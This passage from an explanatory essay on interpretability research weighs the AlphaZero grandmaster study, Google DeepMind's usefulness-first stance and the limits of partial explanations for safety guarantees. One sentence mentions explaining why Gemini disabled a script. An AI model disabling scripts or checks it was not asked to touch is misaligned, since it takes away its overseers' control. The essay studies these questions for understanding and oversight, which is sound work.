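Four players are too few to separate the effect of the new ideas from that of practice or of getting used to AlphaZero's style. The grandmasters also learned from examples, not verbal explanations, so the study doesn't establish that the ideas they learned are the ones AlphaZero uses. The test is still demanding, because leading players have little left to learn from ordinary puzzles. The study also fits neither side's usual description of the dispute, because the researchers used the few directions in the network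 they understood for a practical test, but the benefit they were looking for was knowledge.

### Whether usefulness is a test of truth

The Google DeepMind team wants researchers to judge even ambitious reverse engineering by what it lets them do, not by how closely it reconstructs a network's activations. But it accepts a successful prediction as a proxy task if the phenomenon matters for safety. This is close to the standard of falsifiable claims that Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020. The two sides disagree less about evidence than about which claims are worth testing. A correct prediction about a curve detector in an old image classifier shows that someone understood the detector, but the Google DeepMind team doesn't consider that enough reason to study it.

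The team itself says that practical tasks help researchers find insights that are true, while the North Star helps them find ones that are important. Problems arise when people treat usefulness as sufficient evidence of truth. For example, Makelov and colleagues found a direction that could push GPT-2 small towards the wrong name. That would satisfy someone who only wanted to change the answer, but the model probably didn't use that direction in normal operation.

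A practical failure can also be misleading. Sparse autoencoder probes may have done poorly on harmful requests only because information was lost in reconstruction, so their weak results are little evidence about whether the features were real. A practical test is most informative about an explanation when a false explanation would have failed it. The experiment with "Wait" is a good example, because a base model that couldn't backtrack would have gained little from a signal for when to do it.

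How much understanding is enough depends on the question. The Google DeepMind team suspects that networks contain some readable structure that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. The team is willing to ignore the tail, or to put limits on how much harm it can do. This partial understanding was enough to explain why Gemini disabled a script, because one hypothesis led to a clear prediction that came true.

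A partial explanation of a model would not be enough to guarantee that the model will never behave badly, because the bad behavior could come from the part left unexplained. Gross and colleagues met this problem even in networks that only had to pick the largest of four numbers. Proofs that relied fully on their explanation of the networks guaranteed a much lower accuracy than the networks actually had.
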